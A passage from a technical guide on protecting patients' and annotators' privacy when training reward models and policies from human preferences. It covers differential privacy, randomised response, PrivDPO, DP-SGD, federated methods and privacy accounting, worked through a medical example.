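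Reinforcement learning also leaked training data. A model trained with PPO on mathematics problems reproduced some of them word for word, and the probability it assigned to some training questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised the researchers because PPO rewards good answers, and there is no obvious reason why that would make the questions more likely.

None of this data consisted of human preference pairs, and the method needs control over the marker, which companies that offer closed models do not normally give their users. Matching by meaning also suits Barbero and colleagues' question of whether a competitor could steal useful training data. Reproducing the pattern of a medical question harms nobody if the personal details are gone. But a close paraphrase of the midwife's question would identify her as surely as a copy, so a team that checks only for exact matches could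 miss harmful leaks.

The PPO result implies that even if the reward model reveals nothing, the team can still leak patients' questions by reusing them as prompts for policy training.

### What differential privacy promises

Passing today's attacks does not rule out a better one tomorrow. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack can learn. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected unit, such as one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible outputs,

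P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in O) + δ.

Adding, removing or changing one unit barely affects how likely training is to produce any particular model, so someone who examines the model cannot tell with much confidence which version of the dataset produced it. The privacy budget ε limits this change in probability, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

The number δ allows for rare exceptions. A procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, although it exposes somebody completely every time it runs. Developers should therefore keep δ far below one divided by the number of units.

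Jiang and colleagues show that, under the definition with δ = 0, seeing the output can multiply an attacker's odds about a protected fact by at most e^ε. The table applies this bound to an attacker who initially believes there is a 50% or 10% chance that, for example, a patient preferred answer A.

| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | 50% belief rises to at most | 10% belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
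| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

An ε of 8 therefore guarantees very little. Real attacks usually succeed less than the guarantee allows, so a model with a large ε may still be hard to attack, but the team is then relying on experiments instead of the guarantee, and experiments may show that the protection is too weak. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) attacked DPO models trained on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset and found that differentially private fine-tuning did not reduce membership inference enough. Training on artificial pairs generated under differential privacy brought the attack close to random guessing.

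The privacy budgets of separate releases from the same records add up, so two releases with budgets of 1 and 2 have a combined budget of 3. Further processing of a release adds nothing to that total as long as it does not use the protected data again. A team can therefore use a private reward model for best-of-N on new questions as often as it likes. Training a policy on the original patients' questions uses the protected data again, so it needs its own protection.

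Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population. If the data show that patients with epilepsy prefer frank answers about driving, the model can learn this whether or not the midwife takes part. Someone who knows she has epilepsy can then guess her preference without any breach of the privacy guarantee. The concern about regional averages in the World Values Survey is also about facts at the population level, so protecting individual respondents would not remove it.

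### Label, whole-record or user privacy

Differential privacy protects one unit, and the team decides what counts as a unit. If the team chooses the wrong one, even a small ε can leave the people at risk unprotected.

| Unit | Who gains protection | Against whom | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The person who voted | Someone who knows the prompt and both answers, and studies the model | The prompt, the answers and the fact that the pair was in the data |
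| Whole record | The voter and the writer of the prompt, for one record | Someone who studies the model, even knowing all the other records | Whatever several records about the same person reveal together |
| User | One person, for everything that person contributed | The same | What other contributors wrote about that person, and facts about the group |

Label privacy suits datasets in which paid annotators rate public text. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a summarisation dataset in which the prompts were public Reddit posts, a language model wrote the summaries and annotators chose between them. Only the annotators' choices were private, so adding noise to hide the posts as well would have made the model worse without protecting anyone. The same reasoning would apply if a team paid nurses to compare answers to questions from a published medical exam.

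Label privacy does not protect patients who wrote their own prompts. Suppose a clinician compares two answers to the midwife's question, and the team trains with label privacy at an ε of 0.1. An attacker can learn almost nothing about which answer the clinician preferred, but the sensitive information is in the question, which the model may still memorise and reproduce. Jiang and colleagues say that label privacy is insufficient when prompts or answers contain sensitive information.

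Whole-record privacy covers the question, but only one record at a time. If the clinicians compare four pairs of answers to each question, and two clinicians label each pair, the midwife's question appears in eight records. If each record has an ε of 1, the guarantee for her question weakens to an ε of 8, so a 50% belief about her could rise to 99.97% instead of 73%.

User privacy avoids this by treating everything from one person as a single unit. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to preference training. In the patient-question project, however, "user" is ambiguous. The accounts in the labelling software belong to clinicians, and grouping records by clinician splits the midwife's question across two units. The team should group records by patient, including any later questions from the same patient. If it also wants to protect the clinicians'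 opinions, it has to analyse that guarantee separately.

### Adding noise before or after collection

All these guarantees come from randomness, and the protection depends on who adds it. In the local model, each person's device randomises the data before sending them, for instance by randomised response, which reports the opposite of the true vote with a known probability. The collector never sees the true vote, so people do not have to trust the collector. In the central model, the team collects the true data and adds noise during training, for instance with DP-SGD. The noise protects people from anyone who sees the trained model, but not from the team, a thief who copies the database or a court that orders its disclosure.

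Local noise has to be much larger because each person's vote needs enough noise to hide it on its own. Suppose 1,000 patients vote between two answers and the team wants to estimate the share who preferred the first, with an ε of 1. Under randomised response, the noise in the estimated share has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If a trusted team instead adds noise once, to the final share, the standard deviation is only about 0.14 points.

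The local model also works better for votes than for text. A device can flip a vote, but no equally simple operation hides a question while leaving something a clinician can answer. A project that needs clinicians to read the questions therefore has to trust those clinicians, and in practice it chooses between central training and leaving the data where they are.

### Training without pooling the data

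In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data. A server collects the updated copies, averages them and sends the result back for another round. The clients could be patients' phones, or clinics that already hold the questions lawfully. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, applied this to preference data in a method called FedBis:

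1. A small language model on the client's device writes two answers to each of the user's questions, and the user picks one.
2. Each client trains a binary selector, which reads a question with two answers and outputs "A" or "B". This takes less computing than training a reward model that scores each answer separately.
3. The server averages the selectors from a random sample of clients and repeats the process, 500 times in the experiments.
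4. The server generates pairs of answers to its own prompts, labels them with the finished selector and trains the large model on them with DPO.

The large model therefore never trains on the clients' questions or votes. But a single selector averages the preferences of people who disagree, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. FedBiscuit extends FedBis by training several selectors. The server periodically sends all of them to every client, and each client reports how well each selector fits its votes. The server then groups clients by the selector that suits them, keeping the groups about equal in size. The selectors label the server's pairs by majority vote.

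The next table shows how often a judge model chose the trained model's summaries over human ones. The selectors were built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the clients were 53 annotators from an existing dataset.

| Method | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Federated DPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis | 77.3% | 86.2% |
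| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 83.8% | 91.3% |

Using several selectors did not consistently help. With a smaller selector of half a billion parameters, FedBis beat the three-selector version by 8.2 points on Gemma and 6.3 on Llama 2. Wu and colleagues note that the annotators had met regularly to agree on what makes a good summary, so the extra selectors had little disagreement to capture. On general questions from 200 simulated clients, FedBis gave the best result for Gemma and FedBiscuit for Llama 2, but the gaps were only about half a point. The main comparisons do not include a selector trained on pooled data, so they don't measure how much leaving the data with the clients reduces quality.

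*FedRLHF*, by Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), leaves more of the process with the clients. Each one trains its own copy of the policy, using a reward that combines a shared objective with its user's feedback, and sends only the change in the policy to the server. With ten users of a film-rating site as clients, accuracy at predicting high ratings rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds. The model ranked films much better for some users than for others, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.61. In a second test, five clients trained GPT-2 to write film reviews with a chosen sentiment, and the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68. The federated model eventually overtook one trained on pooled data, but this was a single run, and software simulated the human feedback in both tests.

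### When clients want different things

Majority voting can override a minority on every question. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, train one selector that adapts to each client. An encoder takes as input the difference between the hidden representations of a client's preferred and rejected answers, and summarises the client's taste as a range of likely values for each of 32 numbers. The selector also uses these numbers, so both it and, in the end, the policy can choose differently for different clients.

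Each client has few pairs. Earlier models of this kind tended to give everyone nearly the same summary, which removes the personalisation. Koo and colleagues start each client from a weighted mixture of other clients' summaries and learn which of them resemble its own. A second loss term separates the summaries of different groups.

They tested the method on clients set up to disagree, giving half only comparisons of helpfulness and the other half only comparisons of harmlessness. They then measured how often the trained Gemma model's answers beat a fixed baseline's, using GPT-4o as the judge.

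| Clients | FedBiscuit, helpfulness | FedBiscuit, harmlessness | Variational method, helpfulness | Variational method, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.7% | 82.5% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| 50 | 46.2% | 78.1% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 76.1% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

Both methods got worse as the data were split among more clients, but the variational method still performed much better. It also worked for clients who weren't involved in training. In a separate test, it won 63.2% of comparisons on helpfulness for new clients and 65.3% for those it had trained on. These gains are large, but the conditions were favourable because there were exactly two groups and the researchers told the method to look for two. Patients don't fall into such clear groups. Some differences also shouldn't be personalised at all, since a parent who dislikes warnings still needs to know when a baby's fever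 is an emergency.

Other methods share less. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, keep a small set of personal weights on each client and average only the base model. They report accuracy that is competitive with ordinary federated DPO but not clearly better. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) combines preference signals from the clients' own reward models, so clients share neither their data nor their reward models' parameters. That can suit clinics with different software, though the signals still depend on private data.

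### Why federated learning is no guarantee by itself

Even when the data stays on a device, the model updates computed from it can reveal a vote exactly. Jiang and colleagues show that in DPO, a vote for answer A and a vote for answer B change the model along the same line but in opposite directions. Suppose the current model gives A a 73% chance of winning. A vote for A pushes the model towards A with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for B pushes it towards B with a strength of 0.73. If a client trains on one pair and the server knows the two answers, the server can read the vote from the direction of the update. Combining many pairs makes this harder but does not guarantee a limit on what the server could recover.

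Personalisation leaks further information about clients. FedBiscuit reveals to the server which selector fits each client best, and therefore which clients share preferences. The variational method sends each client's summary to the server and then to clients in the next round, and the published algorithm adds no protective noise to it. The better the method separates people with different values, the more clearly these summaries reveal each person's values.

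Secure aggregation limits what the server sees by having clients hide their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. If two clients have updates of 2 and 5 and share the random number 40, one sends 42 and the other sends −35. The server can compute the sum, 7, but not either update. The protection depends on how many clients contribute to each sum. In the FedBiscuit experiments on general questions, ten clients took part in each round. With three selectors, each sum would combine only about three clients' updates.

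Even a perfectly secure sum can leak private information, and the final model is open to the same membership and extraction attacks as any other model. A formal privacy guarantee still requires limiting each client's contribution and adding noise. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding differential privacy where an application needs formal guarantees or protection against advanced attacks. If each client is a phone, limiting its whole contribution and adding noise protects its user, but if each client is a clinic, the same method would protect the entire clinic at once and need far more noise than protecting one patient. A clinic that already holds the records can instead add noise to protect each patient before it sends an update.

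### A decision procedure

The team should go through these steps before it collects its first question:

1. **Try to manage without patients' data.** Published questions and clinicians' written criteria may be enough. If the scorer already does well on a small sample from the target task, collecting thousands more questions creates a risk for little benefit. The small sample itself still needs the protection below.
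2. **Decide who has to be protected, and from whom.** Paid annotators who rate public text may need only label privacy. When patients write the prompts, the unit should be everything that comes from one patient. If patients would not trust the team with their questions, the data should stay with the clinics, and the training then needs secure aggregation and noise.
3. **De-identify the questions before clinicians read them.** Remove names, dates, places and rare details that the answer does not depend on. The midwife's question becomes "I've just been diagnosed with epilepsy. Can I still drive for work?" This reduces the harm from a leak, but it comes with no mathematical limit on what someone can work out by combining the remaining details with other information. Some questions stay recognisable however the team edits them, and it should leave those out.
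4. **Ask for consent to each specific use.** Having a clinician read a question, training a scorer on it and publishing that scorer are different uses. Patients should also know that the team can delete their question from its files on request, but cannot simply remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it.
5. **Set ε and δ for the chosen unit before training.** The budget has to cover every planned use of the data, including trial runs and any policy training on the same questions. Before release, the team should also run a membership attack on the finished scorer and count how many patients it identifies with few false alarms, because the average can look harmless.
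6. **Check the law separately.** A privacy guarantee is a statement about a training procedure. The law also asks whether the team had a right to collect the data, what it told people, how long it keeps the records and who else receives them. A model with an ε of 1 can come from unlawfully collected data, and a model that leaks can come from data collected with valid consent. Research papers are poor guides here. Wu and colleagues say that European and Californian law may forbid training on private data without explicit consent, but European law recognises other grounds as well, with stricter conditions for health data. The team needs advice from a lawyer who knows the jurisdiction, and an ethics board if the project counts as research.

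## Training a reward model under differential privacy

Once the team has chosen whom to protect, it has to decide where to add randomness in training. If only the votes are sensitive, as when nurses compare answers to published exam questions, the team can randomise the votes and train on the original text. If the questions are sensitive too, the noise has to cover everything the model learns from a record, so the team usually adds it to the gradients. This protects much more but reduces accuracy more.

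### Randomised response

Randomised response protects a vote by sometimes reporting the opposite. For a privacy budget ε, each voter's device reports the true vote with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, each person reports their true preference with probability p = 0.73. A report in favour of answer A is then about 2.7 times as likely from someone who preferred A as from someone who preferred B. This ratio is e^ε, the largest that ε-differential privacy allows.

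Flipping votes weakens the signal. Suppose 70% of clinicians prefer answer A. At ε = 1, only about 59% of the reports favour A, so A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 9, or 0.46 times its original size. Flipping barely changes the random variation in that share, which falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so making up for the weaker signal takes 1/0.46², or about 4.7, times as many votes. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor for reward models. The last column below applies it to the 1,571 clinicians' votes from MedArena.

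| ε | Chance of reporting the true vote | Remaining signal | Votes needed per unflipped vote | Value of 1,571 flipped votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 | 401 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 16.7 | 94 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 4.7 | 335 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.7 | 911 |

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do clearly better than chance. Matching 2,000 unaltered comparisons takes about 9,400 votes when votes are randomly flipped for privacy at ε = 1. A project that relies on a few hundred clinicians will struggle to collect that many.

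### Correcting the loss for flipped votes

A scorer trained on flipped votes with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss learns to predict the reported votes, which are closer to even than the true preferences. At ε = 1, a true score gap of 3.0 shrinks to 0.89, and a gap of 1.0 shrinks to 0.43. The best-fitting gap never exceeds ε, however strong the true preference. This leaves the scorer badly calibrated. Fitting the compressed gaps can also change its rankings, because it uses the same weights for all pairs.

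The team knows how often votes flip, so it can correct for this. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, use

corrected loss = p · loss(reported vote) − (1 − p) · loss(opposite vote).

At ε = 1, the scorer's training loss is 0.73 times the loss for the reported vote minus 0.27 times the loss for the opposite vote. Averaged over the random flips, this equals 2p − 1 = 0.46 times the ordinary loss on the true vote, where p = 0.73 is the probability that a vote is reported unflipped. Training therefore moves in the same direction on average as it would with the true votes, but with more variation from pair to pair.

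On a single pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap in favour of the reported answer grows. Chowdhury and colleagues keep scores bounded by limiting the size of the weights in a simple scorer, but a large network that trains on the same flipped votes several times could memorise them and keep widening the gaps.

Another correction builds the flips into the predicted probability:

P(report favours A) = p · σ(gap) + (1 − p) · σ(−gap).

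The negative logarithm of this probability has a lower limit, so memorising a vote lowers it only slightly further. Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound for this version only for ε above a threshold, because the loss can otherwise lack the curvature their proof needs. Wu and colleagues later proved a bound for every ε, assuming that training finds the best-fitting scorer.

### Local and central noise

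Flipping votes on each device is the local model of privacy. Chowdhury and colleagues compared it with the central model, in which a trusted team adds noise during training, for a scorer that adds up d fixed features with learned weights. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants, the errors in the weights are

local: √(d/n) + √(d/n) / (e^ε − 1)

central: √(d/n) + c(d) / (ε · n).

The first term is the error without privacy, and c(d) is a factor that grows with the number of features. With 100 times as many comparisons, the first term and the local privacy term both fall tenfold, so local privacy still adds the same proportion of error. The central privacy term falls a hundredfold, so it becomes negligible with enough comparisons.

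For the local model, the upper and lower bounds on error match apart from a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible score. For the central model, they also differ by a factor of about d, the number of features, so it is uncertain how much accuracy privacy takes away from a scorer with thousands of features. The central method adds one random term to the loss, and its privacy guarantee holds only if training reaches the exact minimum, which doesn't happen with large networks. In simulations with 3 to 10 features and 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, error was smallest without privacy, larger with central noise and largest with local noise, as expected.

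### What flipped votes do to a trained policy

Wu and colleagues tested local label privacy on a real preference dataset. They flipped the votes on 38,821 pairs about helpfulness, trained a reward model built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and used it to train a policy with PPO. The table also shows how many unflipped votes the training data are worth, according to their formula.

| Training | Equivalent number of unflipped votes | Policy's win rate |
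|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 0.538 |
| ε = 0.1 | 97 | 0.530 |
| ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 0.554 |
| ε = 2 | 22,500 | 0.607 |
| DPO without privacy | 38,821 | 0.704 |

At ε = 0.1, preference training did not improve on the starting model, as expected from about a hundred votes. The small gain at ε = 0.5 could be due to chance, because with 2,313 test pairs each win rate is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. Only the result at ε = 2 is clearly better than no preference training.

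Privacy probably accounts for only part of the nearly 10-point gap between the policy at ε = 2 and the non-private policy. Even with the flips, the votes were still as informative as 58% of the original data, and the non-private policy used DPO instead of a reward model and PPO. Wu and colleagues suggest that both the flips and their cautious adjustment of the scores held the policy back. Running the same method on unflipped votes would have separated the two effects.

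### Adding noise along one direction

Jiang and colleagues propose PrivDPO, a method for protecting votes. Changing a vote moves a DPO update only along a single line, so PrivDPO adds noise along that line. Everything else about the update depends on text that the attacker is assumed to know, so this noise is enough to hide the vote.

Let ψ be the probability that the current model gives to the answer the voter rejected. Ordinary DPO moves the model towards the preferred answer with strength ψ. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

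ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

A negative strength moves the model towards the rejected answer. Suppose the model gives answer A a 73% chance of winning and ε is 1:

| True vote | Ordinary update | PrivDPO, 73% of the time | PrivDPO, 27% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 towards A | 0.85 towards A | 1.31 towards B |
| B | 0.73 towards B | 1.31 towards B | 0.85 towards A |

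Either vote can produce either of the two updates, with probabilities that differ by a factor of e^ε = 2.7, so someone who sees the update can't be sure of the vote. The random updates still average to the ordinary update (0.73 × 0.85 − 0.27 × 1.31 = 0.27).

In practice, the developers multiply each pair's loss by a random weight that has the same effect. They don't need to compute a separate gradient for each pair, so the method works with the usual software for training large models and takes hardly any extra time.

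The next table shows how often the trained models' implicit rewards ranked test pairs correctly on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of 161,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Flipped votes without correction, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 54.6% | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 59.0% | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
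| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% | – | – |

At ε = 1, privacy reduced accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The advantage over uncorrected flipping was largest for the 32-billion-parameter model. The accuracy comparison includes no non-private run above 3 billion parameters, so how much privacy reduces accuracy at 32 billion is unknown. Most results come from one run each, and accuracy varied by about 1 point between runs in preliminary tests.

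An attack for inferring votes from the models trained on Anthropic-HH did 9.76 points better on training pairs than on unseen pairs after ordinary DPO. After PrivDPO, the gap was 0.01 points at ε = 0.5 and 0.58 points at ε = 1.

PrivDPO is closely related to randomised response. Flipping votes at random, applying the corrected loss from Chowdhury and colleagues and dividing the result by 2p − 1 gives exactly PrivDPO's random updates. Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO only with uncorrected flipping and two noisier mechanisms, so much of its improvement over flipped votes comes from a correction that was already available.

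Because of this equivalence, the earlier table of vote values also applies to PrivDPO, so at ε = 0.5 the 161,000 comparisons are worth about 9,700 unflipped ones. The equivalence also means that voters' own devices can do the flipping, which gives the team the same updates without it ever holding the true votes. Finally, it means the method suits an explicit reward model too, because the Bradley–Terry loss has the same form there, although Jiang and colleagues tested only DPO.

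### What repeated passes do to ε

PrivDPO draws new noise each time it uses a vote, and each use reveals a little more about that vote. The privacy budgets of the passes add up, so three passes at ε = 0.5 each have a total ε of 1.5. All the experiments used a single pass.

If the team wants three passes with a total ε of 1, each pass gets an ε of 1/3. Even after averaging over the three passes, the noise variance is about 3.2 times that of a single pass at ε = 1. The team can avoid this by applying the random flip to each vote once, storing the resulting report and deleting the true vote. It can then train on the reports as often as it likes without increasing ε, preferably with the version of the loss that has a lower limit.

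Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, a common step before DPO, can undo the privacy guarantee because it reveals the votes before any noise is added. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning equally on both answers of every pair. The guarantee also requires the noise to stay secret. Their experiments fixed the random seed at 0, which is fine for a benchmark, but in a real project anyone who knew the seed and the code could recompute the noise and remove it.

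### DP-SGD for whole records

Patients' questions need protection for the text as well as the vote. The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient training. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of records and compute each record's gradient separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
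3. Average the shortened gradients and add random noise to every number in the average, with a standard deviation proportional to C.
4. Update the model with the noisy average.

Clipping, or shortening, each record's gradient limits how much that record can change the update, and the noise hides a change of that size. If a patient has several records, the team has to add up their gradients before clipping so that the limit covers the whole patient. Clipping also distorts training because it reduces the influence of the records with the largest gradients, which are often those the model currently gets wrong. These may include unusual patients, so a later fairness check has to look for harm to small groups.

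The noise becomes a serious problem when DP-SGD trains a whole language model. Jiang and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weak privacy guarantee of ε = 16. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long. Storing a separate gradient for each example also took over 80 GB of memory on each processor.

The experiment's settings explain the poor accuracy. With C = 1 and batches of 64 pairs, the sum of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 64. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.37 per weight, but across 3 billion weights its total length is about 20,000. For a reward head with 2,000 weights on a frozen network, the same noise would have a length of about 17. Larger batches also help, because the same amount of noise is added to a sum over more records. The experiment varied neither the batch size nor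 the number of trained weights, so it shows only that this version of DP-SGD fails, not that whole-record privacy is impractical.

### Privacy accounting

DP-SGD uses the data at every step, and privacy accounting computes the total ε and δ. The basic rule adds up the ε values and the δ values of all the steps. These totals are always valid bounds, but they often greatly overstate the privacy loss under the Gaussian noise that DP-SGD adds.

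Suppose training has 100 steps, each using all the records, and each step alone has ε = 0.34 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The basic rule gives a total ε of 34 and a δ of 10⁻³. But 100 independent Gaussian releases reveal as much as one release with a tenth of the noise, which has ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The same training run can therefore be reported with very different values of ε, so a team should check how developers did the accounting before comparing their published values.

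Random batches can lower the total privacy loss further, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. This reduction depends on how the software picks its batches. Jiang and colleagues did not claim it because they shuffled the data and used each pair exactly once. Libraries such as Opacus calculate the noise needed for a chosen ε and δ, but only for the training run the user specifies.

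### Making only the reward model private

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model and then a policy, and each stage can add noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose adding noise only in the first stage. They train the reward model with DP-SGD on all the preference records, then use its scores as they are. For language models, they choose responses by best-of-N sampling, which doesn't use the private records again, so the whole system has the same ε and δ as the reward model.

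Reward training also suits DP-SGD better than policy training does. A slight increase in the probability of an unlikely answer changes its logarithm a lot, so policy gradients can be arbitrarily long and clipping may distort many of them. With a reward head on a frozen network, a record's gradient is at most twice as long as the largest hidden representation. If the team scales every representation to length 1, it can set the clipping threshold C to 2 and clipping will not change any gradient.

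Freezing the network has its own price, about 8 points of accuracy in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, before any privacy noise.

Cho and Sun derived an upper bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. For a fixed penalty weight β, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

d/n + d/(n² · ε²),

where d is the number of features and n the number of records. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the price of privacy. The two are equal at n = 1/ε², which is 100 records for ε = 0.1. Above that, privacy should matter less and less. A separate lower bound shows that no private method can do much better once n is large enough.

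The bound rests on four assumptions:

- **Data:** The reference policy writes both answers independently, and the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- **Score:** The true score is a weighted sum of fixed features of limited size.
- **Variety:** The answers differ in every feature direction, so the data can determine every weight.
- **Coverage:** No policy under consideration makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy does.

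The synthetic experiments show that 1/ε² is far too low an estimate of the crossover to be a practical guide. With seven features, 1,000 pairs and β = 1, the shortfall was 0.043 at ε = 1 and 0.020 at ε = 2. If the formula applied without its hidden constants, privacy would account for a thousandth of the error at ε = 1, and raising ε to 2 would make no visible difference. Fitting the two terms to these results attributes about 0.031 of the 0.043 to privacy and puts the crossover at ε = 1 near 2,500 pairs. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two averages, but the crossover is clearly not at one pair, as the formula without constants would imply.

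The proof also requires a minimum amount of data that grows with the number of features. For a head with 2,000 features and 95% confidence, it requires at least 170,000 comparisons. The proof therefore doesn't cover a team training a head of this size on a few thousand comparisons, though the method may still work for them.

Cho and Sun compared their method with DPO trained with DP-SGD, again in synthetic tests with seven features and ε = 1. Lower figures are better.

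| Penalty weight β | Pairs | Shortfall, private reward model only | Shortfall, private DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.323 | 0.176 |

With a strong penalty (β = 2), private DPO did much worse than the untrained reference policy. A third method, which trained a private reward model on half the data and a private policy on the other half, was slightly worse than the reference policy at the same penalty, with a shortfall of 0.059. With a weak penalty and only 100 pairs, the ranking reversed. A weakly penalized policy follows the scores closely, including their errors from privacy noise. A team with few comparisons should therefore keep the penalty strong or sample only a few candidates in best-of-N.

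Cho and Sun also tested the method on real comparisons, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 32,000 training pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. They report that it outperformed the existing private methods at every privacy budget they tried. These were general chat comparisons, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on patients' questions.

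### A medical project with several private stages

Protecting only the reward model is not enough if later stages use patients' data again. Suppose the team fine-tunes a language model on conversations between patients and doctors, trains a reward model on comparisons from the same patients, and then trains a policy with their questions as prompts. If each stage is private with ε = 1, the total is ε = 3 under basic composition, which adds the ε values.

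To keep the total at 1, the team could give each stage a third of the budget or a third of the patients. Separate groups of patients don't add up, because each person's data enter only one stage. The bound from Cho and Sun suggests what each plan does to the reward model's error:

| Plan with a total ε of 1 | Ordinary error | Privacy error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward model uses patients' data | 1 | 1 |
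| Three stages share the budget | 1 | 9 |
| Three stages use different patients | 3 | 9 |

Splitting the privacy budget across the training stages works better than splitting the patients among them, and using patient data in only one stage works much better than either. For the other stages, the team can fine-tune on public medical text and train the policy on published questions.

The prompts used to train the policy are easy to overlook. A project might describe them as public in one place and take them from patients' conversations in another. If they come from patients and policy training adds no noise, those patients have no privacy guarantee, however small the reward model's ε. Reviewers should ask for a list of the prompts and their sources.

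**A scorer trained on medical comparisons can also learn to recognise who wrote an answer.** If developers always label a physician's reply as preferred and a language model's reply as rejected, the scorer can rank every pair correctly by recognising the physician's style. That doesn't help in best-of-N, where the same model writes every candidate. Such pairs also break the assumption that the reference policy wrote both answers.

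Privacy noise makes it harder to notice when a scorer relies on which model wrote an answer. The scorer can still learn a cue that appears in all 10,000 training pairs, but it may not learn a pattern that appears in only five. With randomised response at ε = 1, the noise reverses the majority of five unanimous votes about 12% of the time. A scorer that relies on authorship could therefore keep its high test accuracy under strong privacy while becoming much less accurate on rare medical cases. To check for this, the team should have clinicians compare pairs in which the same model wrote both answers, and measure the scorer's accuracy on those pairs separately.

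Label privacy is pointless for preference data in which the physician's answer is always preferred, because anyone who can tell which answer the physician wrote already knows the label.

### Checking a claimed ε

A published ε means little without the details behind it. The team should check these points in its own project and in any private model it plans to adopt:

1. **The protected unit.** Find out whether the guarantee covers a vote, a record or a person. If it covers a record, multiply ε by the largest number of records that any patient contributed. The value of δ grows even faster.
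2. **The value of δ.** For 5,000 patients, one divided by the number of protected units is 0.0002, so a δ of 10⁻³ is unacceptable and one of 10⁻⁶ is reasonable.
3. **Every stage that used the data.** List supervised fine-tuning, reward training, policy prompts and any choice based on patients' held-out comparisons, such as when to stop training. A stage adds nothing only if it worked entirely from outputs that were already private.
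4. **The tuning runs.** If the team tries ten settings on the same patients at ε = 1 each and keeps the best, the basic rule gives a total of 10, even if it deletes the other nine models. Tuning on public chat comparisons avoids this. Tuning on a separate group of patients keeps the main group's budget intact, but the tuning group needs a guarantee of its own.
5. **The accounting method.** The report should state the batch size, the number of passes, how the software chose batches and which rule it used to combine the steps. It should also confirm that the random seed is secret.
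6. **The accuracy that remains.** Compare the private scorer with the same scorer trained without noise and with the untrained starting model, both on the clinicians' sample.

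## Measuring whether a reward model scores groups unequally

A good overall accuracy can hide a group for which the scorer fails. Suppose 5% of patients write in a second language, and the scorer is 75% accurate for everyone else but no better than chance for them. Its overall accuracy is still 73.8%. Training under differential privacy makes such failures more likely. The team should therefore audit the version of the scorer that will go into use, and ask three separate questions:

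| Question | What to compare | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does it score text by or about one group lower? | Average scores | Equally good texts for each group, ideally the same text with only the sign of the group changed |
| Does it make more mistakes for one group? | Accuracy | Preference pairs for each group, with labels the team trusts |
| Whose opinions does it reward? | The scorer's favoured options and each group's answers | Survey answers from people who stated their group |

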